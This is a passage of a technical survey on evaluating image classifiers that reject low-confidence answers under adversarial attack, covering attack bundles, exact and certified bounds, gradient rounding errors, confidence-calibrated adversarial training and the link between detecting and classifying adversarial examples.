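| Failure rate at t = 0.9 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Failure rate at t = 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

MaxConfidence bundles one targeted attack per wrong class, and Goodfellow points out that random restarts are also a bundle. An evaluator who uses two step sizes and five restarts on a ten-class network runs 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 attacks per image.

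The attacks in the bundle have to produce wrong answers confident enough to pass the threshold. The Carlini–Wagner attack in CleverHans, for example, has a confidence setting with a default of 0. Higher values give more confident wrong answers but need larger changes to the image. At the default, the attack mostly produces images close to the decision boundary, and a threshold of 0.9 rejects them.

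A classifier with random outputs may score the same input 0.95 on one call and 0.70 on the next, so Goodfellow suggests choosing the input with the best average score over several calls.

### What extra steps and restarts reveal

Goodfellow tested bundling on the regularised MNIST network from the MaxConfidence paper, with ε = 0.3. An attack with 1,000 steps of size 0.04 was stronger than one with 40 steps of size 0.1, and bundling both with random noise was slightly stronger still. Goodfellow added the noise to counter gradient masking, since random changes need no gradient. Running each attack from several starting points instead of one strengthened the bundle further.

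The short attack failed even though its 40 steps of 0.1 could cover each pixel's allowed range, at most 0.6, more than six times. On a linear classifier, log p_j has a single peak for each class, so an attack with that much reach should end close to it. Longer and repeated searches did better, which suggests that this network's log p_j surface is more complicated within the budget. Smaller steps may also have helped by letting the attack settle nearer to a maximum.

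A single run is therefore not a safe estimate of the maximum, even on MNIST. The failure rate can also seem to level off as attacks are added while it is still far below the maximum. Suppose an attack could fool a network on every image, but any one run succeeds on half the images and has only a 5% chance of success on each of the others. One run gives a failure rate of 52.5%. A second raises it to 54.9%, a gain of 2.4 points when 45 are still missing. After 50 runs, the rate is about 96%.

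Real images vary more than this, and Goodfellow's small gains may well mean that the bundle was near the true curve. He plots the results as curves without stating failure rates, so the gains are hard to judge. Running more attacks of a similar kind also can't reveal harmful inputs that all of them miss for the same reason.

### Attacked images that look more certain than clean ones

An attacker doesn't need a specialised attack to get past a confidence threshold on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested fourteen publicly released networks with standard designs, including ResNets and VGGs. They used projected gradient descent with ten steps and a random start, on 500 test images per run and three runs per network.

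They use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well softmax confidence separates clean images from attacked ones. The AUROC is the chance that a random clean image has higher confidence than a random attacked one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the attacked image usually has the higher confidence. At ε = 8/255, the AUROC was 0.023, so the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98% of clean–attacked pairs.

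An AUROC covers all thresholds at once and gives no failure rate at any of them, but it does limit how many attacked images a threshold can reject. Suppose the threshold accepts 90% of clean images and rejects a share r of attacked ones. In every pair that combines an accepted clean image with a rejected attacked one, the clean image has the higher confidence. Those pairs make up 0.9r of the total, so 0.9r can't exceed the AUROC. The last column follows from this:

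| Budget ε | AUROC of softmax confidence | Attacked images accepted if 90% of clean ones are |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | at least 59% |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | at least 88% |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | at least 97% |

Some accepted images may still be classified correctly, especially at 2/255, where the attack can change the image least. This hardly matters at the larger budgets, since in a separate test on four of the networks, a 20-step version of the attack changed the prediction on 98% of images at 4/255 and on all of them at 8/255.

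It may seem surprising that this attack produces such confident answers, because standard projected gradient descent raises the training loss, −log p_y, and a linear classifier can reach its highest loss with two wrong classes sharing the probability. The gradient of the loss shows why one class often wins anyway:

∇(−log p_y) = Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y).

The attack moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability, so a class that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. The linear example ended in a tie because the same changes to the input raised the scores of both wrong classes. The low AUROCs suggest that such ties are uncommon on these networks. A maximum-confidence attack could only have raised the wrong-class confidence further.

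The failure is specific to attacks. On clean images, the same networks' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.920.

Reversing the rule to reject images with suspiciously high confidence would offer little protection against an attacker who knows about it. The reversal would turn the 0.023 into 0.977, but the attacker could stop when confidence reaches the level typical of clean images, which would take fewer changes than the original attack.

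Kalita and Singh also tried a score that doesn't rely on confidence alone. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a 2° rotation, a slight blur and JPEG compression, and measured how much the prediction changed. This consistency score separated clean from attacked images with AUROCs of 0.829, 0.800 and 0.726 at the three budgets. Measuring how much the network's last hidden layer changed under the same alterations worked better, with AUROCs between 0.888 and 0.936.

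Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker a second aim of keeping the new prediction stable under the six alterations. With a heavy weight on stability at 4/255, attacked images looked more stable than clean ones and the score's AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the label. They conclude that under this objective an attacker can rarely both fool the network and keep the prediction stable. But with a lighter weight at 8/255, 86% of the attacks succeeded and the score's AUROC was only 0.67. They didn't test stronger objectives and make no claim of robustness.

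### Exact answers from a solver

An attack that reaches a confidence of nearly 1 on an undefended network is almost at the true maximum. The gap between the attack and the maximum matters when a network seems to resist. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* recommends that designers try its attacks on a new defence before relying on it, but a defence that survives them may still fall to another. To rule that out, the evaluator needs an upper bound on the confidence that any attack could reach.

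*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives an exact test of robustness for ReLU networks. It expresses the network and the budget as linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Standard software can then either find an input within the budget on which a wrong class has a higher logit than the true one, or prove that none exists.

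The first step is to find a lower limit l and an upper limit u on what each hidden unit can receive when the input stays within the budget. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and simply passes its value along. If u is zero or less, it is always off. Only a unit that might switch needs a 0-or-1 variable, a. Writing h for what the unit receives and v for what it outputs, the constraints are

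v ≥ h, v ≥ 0, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ h − l(1 − a).

For example, when l = −2, u = 3 and a = 1, the first and last constraints force v = h. When a = 0, the second and third force v = 0, and the first then requires h ≤ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

Choosing 0 or 1 for every such unit selects one of the linear regions from the previous section, and the solver can discard large groups of regions together. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, it took an average of 3.5 seconds per image, nearly all spent finding the limits. On at least half the images, it didn't have to branch. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated the limits for all valid images instead of only those within the budget, the average rose to 58 seconds.

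The method is fast partly because a large fraction of the units can't switch within the budget, which also supports the linear picture for small budgets on the networks tested. The method handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, but it guarantees exact answers for every image only if the solver has enough time, and most of the experiments had a limit of 20 minutes per image.

On one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, the solver found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested, it also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack did. This is direct evidence that such an attack can miss adversarial examples, whereas Goodfellow's bundle provided only indirect evidence.

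These results concern only labels, but they still limit the failure rate of a classifier with a confidence threshold, because a confident wrong answer is also a wrong answer. No attack on that MNIST classifier within the budget can have a failure rate above 4.38%, whatever the threshold. The experiment doesn't determine the rate at t = 0.9, which could be much lower.

The solver could get closer with a small change. It accepts only linear conditions, and p_j ≥ t isn't linear in the logits, but two linear conditions bracket it. If class j has a probability of at least t, its logit must lead every other logit by at least

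ln(t / (1 − t)).

Conversely, with K classes, a lead over every other logit of

ln((K − 1)t / (1 − t))

is enough to guarantee a probability of t. For ten classes and t = 0.9, the two leads are 2.20 and 4.39. If the solver proves that no wrong class can lead by 2.20, the threshold is safe on that image. If it finds an input where one leads by 4.39, the threshold fails. The images in between remain undecided, though evaluating the true confidence of any input the solver returns would settle some of them.

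### Certified ceilings on confidence

A less exact method bounds confidence directly. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) applies it to images that belong to none of a network's classes, such as a chimpanzee shown to a CIFAR-10 network, where any confident answer is wrong.

They use interval bound propagation, which tracks lower and upper limits on the value each unit could have. For the input layer, these are each pixel's value minus ε and plus ε. To get the upper limit of a unit in the next layer, the method multiplies positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and negative weights by the lower limits. It does the reverse for the lower limit, applies the ReLU to both and moves on to the next layer. This takes little more computation than running the network normally.

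At the last layer, it gives an upper limit D_kl on how far the logit of class k can lead that of class l. The probability of class k can then never exceed

1 / (1 + Σ_{l≠k} exp(−D_kl)),

and the largest of these values over all classes is a ceiling on confidence throughout the budget. For an ordinary image with true class y, we would leave y out when taking the largest value, which gives a ceiling on wrong-class confidence. It's the counterpart of the ceiling for linear classifiers, with guaranteed limits on the logits in place of constant slopes.

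The ceiling can be much too high, because the method treats units as independent when they aren't. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two hidden units both output its value. If class A's lead over class B is 10 times the first unit minus 10 times the second, the lead is always zero and both classes have a probability of 0.5. Interval bound propagation pairs the first unit's highest value with the second unit's lowest and gets a maximum lead of 10 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 2. The resulting ceiling of 0.88 is valid but too high to help a defender whose threshold is 0.8.

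In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the limits on the leads were so large early in training that minimising the confidence ceiling directly caused numerical problems. They got useful ceilings by training the network to keep them low. The method can therefore certify networks designed for it, but an uninformative ceiling on another network isn't evidence that it is vulnerable.

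The chimpanzee example compares several networks at an L∞ budget of 0.01, a change that is hardly visible. A plain CIFAR-10 network was overconfident on the original photograph. A network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images did so on the original, but became overconfident after an attack within the budget. A network trained on attacked images kept its confidence low under attack, but without any guarantee. For the network trained directly on the confidence ceiling, the confidence in every class provably stays below 22.7% everywhere within the budget.

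Confidence in a ten-class network can't be below 10%, so the true maximum for that last image lies between 10% and 22.7%, and any attack result would narrow the range from below. If all the leads had the same limit, 22.7% would correspond to a lead of about 0.97. No attack within the budget can bring this image to a confidence threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. But this is only one image, with a small budget and no true class. A photograph of a dog does have a true class, so high confidence can be justified even before an attack.

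Limiting how far the logits can move can also put a ceiling on confidence. Kalita and Singh prove that the label can change only if the logits move by an L2 distance of at least the predicted class's lead divided by √2. Their argument extends to confidence. If the true class leads by 3, the logits have to move by at least 2.1 to change the label and at least 3.7 to give a wrong class a probability of 0.9.

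Kalita and Singh measure how far six mild alterations move the logits on a sample of images, then certify new images whose top logit has a large enough lead. When they allowed a 5% risk that an image would be certified and then change label, the rule certified 23% of images on average, and the error rate was at most 0.3% in all 84 runs. The guarantee covers slight blurring and rotation, but not an attacker who chooses the worst change within a budget. Covering such an attacker would require knowing how far the logits can move under every allowed attack.

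### Gradients lost to rounding

Rounding error causes some of the gap between the confidence that attacks reach and the true maximum. A very confident network produces probabilities so close to 1 that rounding them to the computer's limited precision can corrupt the gradient.

Suppose that the true class leads the only other class by 20. Its probability is about 1 − 0.000000002. Near 1, a 32-bit number can only resolve differences of about 0.00000006, so the computer stores the probability as exactly 1. The gradient of the training loss should be

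p_o (∇z_o − ∇z_y),

where o is the other class. In practice, software calculates it as (p_y − 1)∇z_y + p_o∇z_o. The first term has now become zero, while the second survives because 32-bit numbers can represent values near zero very finely.

The computed gradient can point in the wrong direction. For example, if ∇z_y is (2, −1) and ∇z_o is (1, 1) for two pixels, the correct direction is (−1, 2), so the attack should darken the first pixel and brighten the second. But the computed direction is (1, 1), so an attack that uses only the signs will brighten both. When the lead exceeds about 104, p_o and the gradient both become zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, p_y already rounds to 1 at a lead of 9.

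Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, study these errors and propose a remedy. They multiply all the logits by a factor c before applying the softmax, where

c = t* / (z₁ − z₂),

z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, and t* is a number chosen to make the important part of the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. (It has nothing to do with the confidence threshold t.) The attack treats c as a constant when it computes the gradient, and recalculates it at every step because the logits change.

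With two classes, t* is the value of t that maximises t/(1 + exp(t)), about 1.28. In the example with a lead of 20, c is therefore 0.064. The scaled lead is 1.28, the true class's scaled probability is 0.78, and neither part of the gradient vanishes. An earlier version, published in 2023, used t* = 1. In the two-class case, this gives 97% of the maximum, which may help explain why the new version is only slightly better.

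Yu and colleagues compared the losses using attacks of 100 steps and took AutoAttack's results, which need at least 4,900, as the reference. AutoAttack is itself a bundle, since an image counts as broken if any of its attacks succeeds. These are some of the accuracies that remained under L∞ attack, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST and the training method in brackets:

| Network | Data | Standard loss | Rescaled loss | AutoAttack |
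|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Uncovering limits) | CIFAR-10 | 67.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| ResNet-18 (Neural level sets) | CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| WRN-28-10 (MMA training) | CIFAR-10 | 47.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Small network (Fast adversarial training) | MNIST | 86.82% | 86.59% | 82.93% |

On the first two networks, rescaling removes almost all of the difference from AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 result is the most striking, because the standard attack made the network look nearly twice as accurate as it was. On the other two, most of the difference remains, so the attack must be failing on some images for other reasons. Rescaling made almost no difference on a further MNIST network, with 93.07% accuracy against 93.06%. AutoAttack's figures are only upper limits on the true accuracy. All of these results count changed labels, regardless of confidence.

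Rounding is only one possible reason for the improvement. With several classes, scaling the logits also changes the weight of each wrong class in the gradient. If the true class has a logit of 20 and wrong classes A and B have 10 and 5, A has about 150 times the weight of B without scaling, but only 1.6 times with c = 0.1. The more even weighting may help the attack explore, but it also favours raising both logits together, which splits the probability between A and B when the attacker wants it on one class. An attacker who has to meet a confidence threshold would do better to finish with the original logits, and must measure confidence on them in any case.

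MaxConfidence suffers less from this problem than an untargeted attack if its inner optimiser maximises log p_j, whose gradient is ∇z_j − Σ_k p_k∇z_k. At the start, when the network is almost certain of the true class y, this gradient is close to ∇z_j − ∇z_y and is not scaled by a tiny factor. Maximising p_j directly has the same solution but multiplies the gradient by p_j, which may be too small to store. With the logarithm, rounding becomes severe only when p_j is almost 1, and by then the attack has already passed any threshold a defender is likely to use.

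## Networks trained to lose confidence under attack

Attacks get past confidence thresholds on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks because those networks tend to be more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. Stutz and colleagues tried to reverse this with confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains a network to lose confidence as an attack moves an image away from the original. If the method works, the network may still pick the wrong class, but its confidence will be too low to pass the threshold.

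### A training target that fades

Ordinary adversarial training attacks each training image and teaches the network to give the altered image its original label with full confidence. CCAT also trains on attacked images, but with a different target. For a change δ and K classes, the target is

ỹ = λ(δ) · onehot(y) + (1 − λ(δ)) · 1/K,

where onehot(y) is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and

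λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ.

An unaltered image has λ = 1 and keeps its normal label. A change that uses the whole budget has λ = 0, and the target is then uniform, with the same probability for every class. The parameter ρ controls how quickly the target fades. With ten classes, the target probability for the true class is:

| Size of change | Ordinary adversarial training | CCAT, ρ = 1 | CCAT, ρ = 10 |
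|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1ε | 1 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0.2ε | 1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5ε | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| ε | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10, so the target is close to uniform over most of the budget. Half of each training batch is clean images, which trains the network to stay confident on them. The attack used in training maximises confidence in a wrong class, since a confidence threshold would miss high-confidence errors.

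The uniform target is also meant to influence the network's behaviour outside the training budget. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be confident right up to the edge of the budget but doesn't constrain it beyond that. Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why attackers often find adversarial examples just past the edge. They hope that a network trained to make uniform predictions at the edge will keep making them further out. When images of a handwritten 2 and a 7 were blended in varying proportions, an adversarially trained network stayed confident even on meaningless blends, while CCAT's predictions quickly became uniform.

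CCAT can also provably resolve a conflict between training images. Suppose 70% of inputs sit at one point and belong to class A, the other 30% sit at a second point and belong to class B, and the attacker can turn either into the other. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to predict both labels at both points, so the best network predicts A with a probability of 0.7 at both and misclassifies 30% of the inputs. With CCAT, the best network gives A a probability of 0.85 at the first point and B a probability of 0.65 at the second. It classifies both points correctly, although a confidence threshold of 0.9 would reject both predictions.

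CCAT depends heavily on its confidence threshold. Under a maximum-confidence attack with no threshold, CCAT misclassified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained network misclassified 61.3%. A threshold that rejects at most 1% of correct answers on clean images lowered CCAT's error rate to 63.0%, but the other network's only to 60.9%. Most of the adversarially trained network's wrong answers were therefore confident enough to pass the threshold.

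### Climbing out of a plateau

CCAT also makes gradient-based attacks harder. On a clean image of a 3, the network's confidence in each wrong digit starts near zero. As the attack moves away from that image, the predictions flatten, and with ten classes the confidence in each wrong digit rises to about 0.1. Confidence barely changes from point to point there, so the gradient is little help in choosing a direction. If a confident wrong answer exists nearby, it may be a narrow peak that a fixed step jumps over.

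The main attack that Stutz and colleagues built for this surface, PGD-Conf, works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Take the signs of the gradient of the leading wrong class's probability, and average them with the directions of earlier steps, giving the earlier ones a weight of 0.9. This is called momentum.
3. Try a step of 0.001 in the averaged direction and project the result back into the budget.
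4. Keep the step only if wrong-class confidence rises. Otherwise, stay put and divide the step size by 1.1. This is called backtracking.
5. After 1,000 iterations, return the most confident point found.

Momentum helps the search cross flat regions, and backtracking stops it from oscillating around a maximum. After 24 rejected steps, the step size is about a tenth of what it was.

The attack's starting point also matters. A common random start draws each pixel's change separately from the allowed range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at least one nearly always lands close to the limit, and the attack starts in the region where CCAT has learned to predict a uniform distribution. Stutz and colleagues instead draw the overall size of the change evenly between 0 and ε. Four in five of these starts still lie beyond 0.2ε, where the training target is already close to uniform, so the researchers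 also run the attack from the original image.

They tested these choices on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers. The errors below count only answers that pass the threshold, and "AT" is ordinary adversarial training:

| Attack | Start | Error, AT | Error, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent, 300 steps | original image | 30.8% | 2.6% |
| With momentum, 300 steps | original image | 38.1% | 2.6% |
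| With momentum and backtracking, 200 steps | original image | 46.2% | 5.0% |
| With momentum and backtracking, 1,000 steps | original image | 49.9% | 22.8% |
| With momentum and backtracking, 2,000 steps | original image | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| With momentum and backtracking, 2,000 steps | random | 51.8% | 5.2% |

Plain ascent found almost no errors beyond CCAT's 2.1% error on clean images. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded that the defence was nearly perfect. Against ordinary adversarial training, plain ascent found more than half of the errors that the best attack found.

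The final evaluation combined seven attacks, with a total of 84 starts, and 5,000 random changes, and kept the most confident wrong answer for each image. Several of the attacks use only the network's outputs and don't need a gradient. The combination raised CCAT's error on SVHN to 39.1%, whereas the best single run reached 23.6% and the next best 13.7%. For the adversarially trained network, the combination reached 56.0% and the best single run 52.1%. The large gap for CCAT is a reason for caution, because if each run finds errors that the others miss, a better attack may well find more.

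### Robust test error at a threshold

The measure in these tests is robust test error at a threshold t. Count an image in the numerator if the attacker can produce some version of it that the network misclassifies with confidence of at least t. Count it in the denominator if any allowed version, right or wrong, has confidence of at least t. The unaltered image counts as an allowed version. Then

robust test error at t = numerator / denominator.

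The failure rate has the same numerator as the robust test error, but its denominator is the total number of images. If 900 of 1,000 images have an acceptable version and 360 have a confident wrong one, the robust test error is 40% and the failure rate is 36%.

Stutz and colleagues set t separately for each network by their 1% rule, which gave a threshold of about 0.6 for CCAT on SVHN. These are their results for the full bundle of attacks. Both networks saw only L∞ attacks during training, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and both trained on half clean and half attacked images:

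| Data | Network | L∞, as in training | Larger L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AT | 1.7% | 100.0% | 81.5% | 24.6% | 23.9% |
| MNIST | CCAT | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

The larger L∞ budgets were 0.4 and 0.06. The L0 budget limits the number of changed pixels to 15 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

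CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training on the attacks used to train both, and far better on most of the others. The exception was the larger L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, where both networks failed on nearly every image. This failure is serious because CCAT was supposed to keep predictions uniform beyond the training budget. CCAT succeeded on another test of this idea, in which the attack started from random noise and raised confidence within the usual L∞ budget. The threshold rejected all of these images for CCAT but accepted 75% of them for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

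Without a threshold, CCAT also misclassified fewer clean CIFAR-10 images, 10.1% against 16.6%. But its protection on CIFAR-10 was weak even by its designers' measurements. Its robust test error was 68.4%, calculated over at least 89% of images, since it classified about 90% of clean images correctly and the threshold accepted 99% of those. The attacks therefore succeeded on at least 61% of all images.

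### Stronger attacks on CCAT

The warning from the SVHN runs proved justified. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) gives results for CCAT networks trained with the original set-up and attacked in two ways. One attack is PGD with backtracking, using 1,000 iterations and 10 restarts. The other also seeks confident wrong answers but tries a range of step sizes. The figures are for robustness with detection, so lower means that the attack did better:

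| Data | Perturbations | PGD with backtracking | Attack with several step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | seen in training | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | unseen | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | seen in training | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN | unseen | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | seen in training | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | unseen | 38.2% | 8.8% |

CCAT's main claimed advantage was protection against unseen perturbations. The stronger attack removed most of this protection on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but much less of it on MNIST. Because a single figure covers all unseen perturbations, it is unclear which of the original L2, L1 and L0 results survive, and these results need retesting before anyone relies on them.

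Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, tested CCAT on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and a threshold that rejects at most 5% of correct answers. Under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, the network was right on 51.7% of the images it accepted. Under an attack with multiple target classes, this fell to 34.2%. CCAT's apparent strength depended much more on the choice of attack than that of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, whose accuracy fell only from 57.6% to 53.7% under the same change. Both attacks are designed only to produce a wrong label, so even 34.2% may be too high.

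### How much confidence ordinary adversarial training leaves

A strict threshold can still help an adversarially trained network if the budget is small. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, explain why with a short proof. If a wrong class has a probability of at least p, the true class has at most 1 − p, so the cross-entropy loss is at least −ln(1 − p). Let R be the average loss under the worst allowed attack on each image. The share of images on which an attack can reach wrong-class confidence p is then at most

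R / −ln(1 − p).

If a network's average worst-case cross-entropy loss is R, the share of images on which an attack can make it assign probability p or more to a wrong class is at most R / [−ln(1 − p)]. Otherwise, those images alone would push the average loss above R. With R = 0.7, the limit is 30% at p = 0.9 and 15% at p = 0.99, but at p = 0.5 it is above 100% and gives no information. Training that makes R fairly small can therefore rule out many confident errors while leaving many hesitant ones. For p above 1/2, this share is the network's failure rate under a perfect maximum-confidence attack. The limit holds only if R is the true worst-case loss, and an attack can give only a lower bound on that loss.

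Wu and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with an L∞ budget of about 0.03. They used the same class-by-class procedure as MaxConfidence, with 10 random starts, on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly:

| Budget | Wrong answers, no threshold | Wrong answers at t = 0.9 | Wrong answers at t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
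| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 16.0% |

The threshold of 0.9 accepted between 87% and 90% of the clean images, and 0.99 accepted between 73% and 77%. At a budget of 0.010, the 0.9 threshold rejected four-fifths of the wrong answers and about an eighth of the correct ones. At 0.030, it rejected only about a seventh of the wrong answers. On a normally trained network, even a threshold of 0.99 had almost no effect at the smallest budget, lowering the share of wrong answers from 99.3% to 98.9%.

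A second experiment in the same paper shows that an attack can underestimate the failure rate. Using a different attack with a budget of about 0.03, Wu and colleagues found wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.9 on 26 of 300 random test images. From this they derived a statistical upper limit of 18.7% for the whole distribution. But the class-by-class attack found such answers on 29.7% of correctly classified images, which is roughly 26% of all images given a clean error of about 13%. The statistical limit accounts for the small sample but assumes that the attack finds a confident wrong answer whenever one exists.

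Wu and colleagues doubt that training can enforce correct labels over a budget as large as 0.03. They suggest enforcing them only within about 0.01 and encouraging low confidence further out, an idea close to CCAT's.

### Adding a second score

Pang and colleagues combine confidence with an estimate of the probability of the true class. The true-class probability would be an ideal score. If confidence is above 1/2 and the answer is right, the true class has more than 1/2. If the answer is wrong, the true class has less than 1/2. A deployed classifier doesn't know the true class, so they train an extra part of the network to output a number A between 0 and 1, and use

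second score = confidence × A.

The ideal value of A is the true class's probability divided by the confidence. It equals 1 for a right answer and is small for a confident wrong one.

They prove that the two scores together separate right answers from wrong ones if A is accurate enough. Suppose A is always within ξ/2 of its ideal value, and the classifier accepts only answers with confidence c above 1/(2 − ξ). For a right answer, the second score is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is more than 1/2. For a wrong answer, the true class has confidence at most 1 − c, so the second score is at most 1 − c + cξ/2, which is less than 1/2. Rejecting answers with a second score below 1/2 therefore removes all the errors.

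For example, let ξ = 0.2, which requires confidence above 0.56. Suppose an attacked image has a probability of 0.90 on a wrong class and 0.08 on the true one. The ideal A is 0.09, so the actual A can be at most 0.19 and the second score at most 0.17, and the classifier rejects the image.

The proof assumes that A stays accurate on attacked images, but an attacker can try to make it inaccurate. In the example, raising A to 0.56 would get the image accepted. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and an operator can't check A's accuracy without the true label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the error is unknown when the method is in use, and that only about half of the adversarial examples in one of their tests met the theorem's conditions.

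Most of their experiments use the second score alone. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, replacing confidence with the second score raised accuracy on accepted images from 57.3% to 58.2% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. The method also outperformed rejection by confidence under five adaptive attacks that targeted the classifier and the second score together.

Another test measured the smallest L∞ change needed to fool the network. Fooling both the classifier and the second score took 2.6 times as large a change as fooling the classifier alone. But to fool the second score, the attack had to push it above its median on the training images. That threshold would reject about half of those images, so a realistic one would be easier to pass.

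### From detecting attacks to correcting them

Strong claims about rejection have a surprising consequence, which Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, sets out. He calls a classifier that may decline robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and either declines or answers correctly on every version within distance ε. Given such a classifier, he builds one that never declines and withstands attacks up to ε/2:

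1. Run the original classifier on the possibly attacked input. If it answers, give that answer.
2. If it declines, search every input within ε/2 for one on which it answers, and give that answer.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2. Any input found in step 2 is at most another ε/2 away, so it lies within ε of x. Within that distance, the original classifier must either decline or answer correctly. It didn't decline this input, so its answer is correct. The search always finds such an input, because x itself lies within ε/2 of the attacked image. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect n errors can correct n/2.

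The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands attacks up to ε/2 can be made robust with rejection up to ε if it declines every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. However, it then also declines clean images near a decision boundary.

For a confidence threshold, step 2 amounts to looking for a nearby image with confidence of at least t. Wu and colleagues had already tried a practical version that looks for the most confident image nearby. They generated 9,000 attacked images with a budget of 0.010 and searched within another 0.010 of each. The search restored the correct label on 94 of the 352 images where the attack had changed it, and made the label wrong on 27 of the other 8,648. They also give a condition with the same factor of two. For the search to be reliable against attacks of size 0.010, confidence must separate right from wrong answers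 out to a distance of 0.020.

Tramèr's construction requires a perfect search, which is infeasible for a deep network, so it isn't a practical defence. He uses it to check whether a claim is plausible. Suppose a paper claims 90% robust accuracy with rejection at an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. If the claim were true, the construction would turn the defence into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best known result at that budget without extra data was about 79%, so either the claim is wrong or the defence contains a breakthrough that its designers haven't noticed.

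Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed 75% robust accuracy for a 2019 detector at an L2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to be robust on MNIST at an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the digit with a different one.

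The check casts doubt on these claims but doesn't refute them, because a classifier with unlimited time to search might be more robust than any practical one. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of training data rather than computing power. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones, and his construction uses no more training data than the original detector.

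Defences with a mathematical guarantee fit the pattern closely. The best certified classifier considered had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. For a classifier at 8/255 and a detector at 16/255, the figures were 33% and 32%.

A claim can also pass the check from Tramèr's reduction and still be wrong. CCAT's failure rate of at least 61% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03 implies a classifier with at most 39% robust accuracy at 0.015. Classifiers had already achieved 79% at about that budget, so the reduction would have given no reason to doubt CCAT's result. Yet a stronger attack sharply lowered CCAT's measured robustness.

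### Fitting the attack to the defence

According to Tramèr, the implausible claims arose mainly because most of the detectors' designers tested a few fixed attacks and concluded that their detector would stop all attacks. A fixed attack isn't designed to evade the particular detector being tested. Carlini and Wagner in 2017, and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, later broke many of these defences with attacks built for each one.

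Adding the detector's score to the attack's objective is often not enough. Stutz and colleagues added it but still needed backtracking, a start from the original image and 1,000 iterations to find errors that simpler searches had missed. The attack that later did better against CCAT was also designed to produce confident wrong answers. Evaluators therefore have to adapt the search as well as the objective, and settings that work on one network may fail on another.

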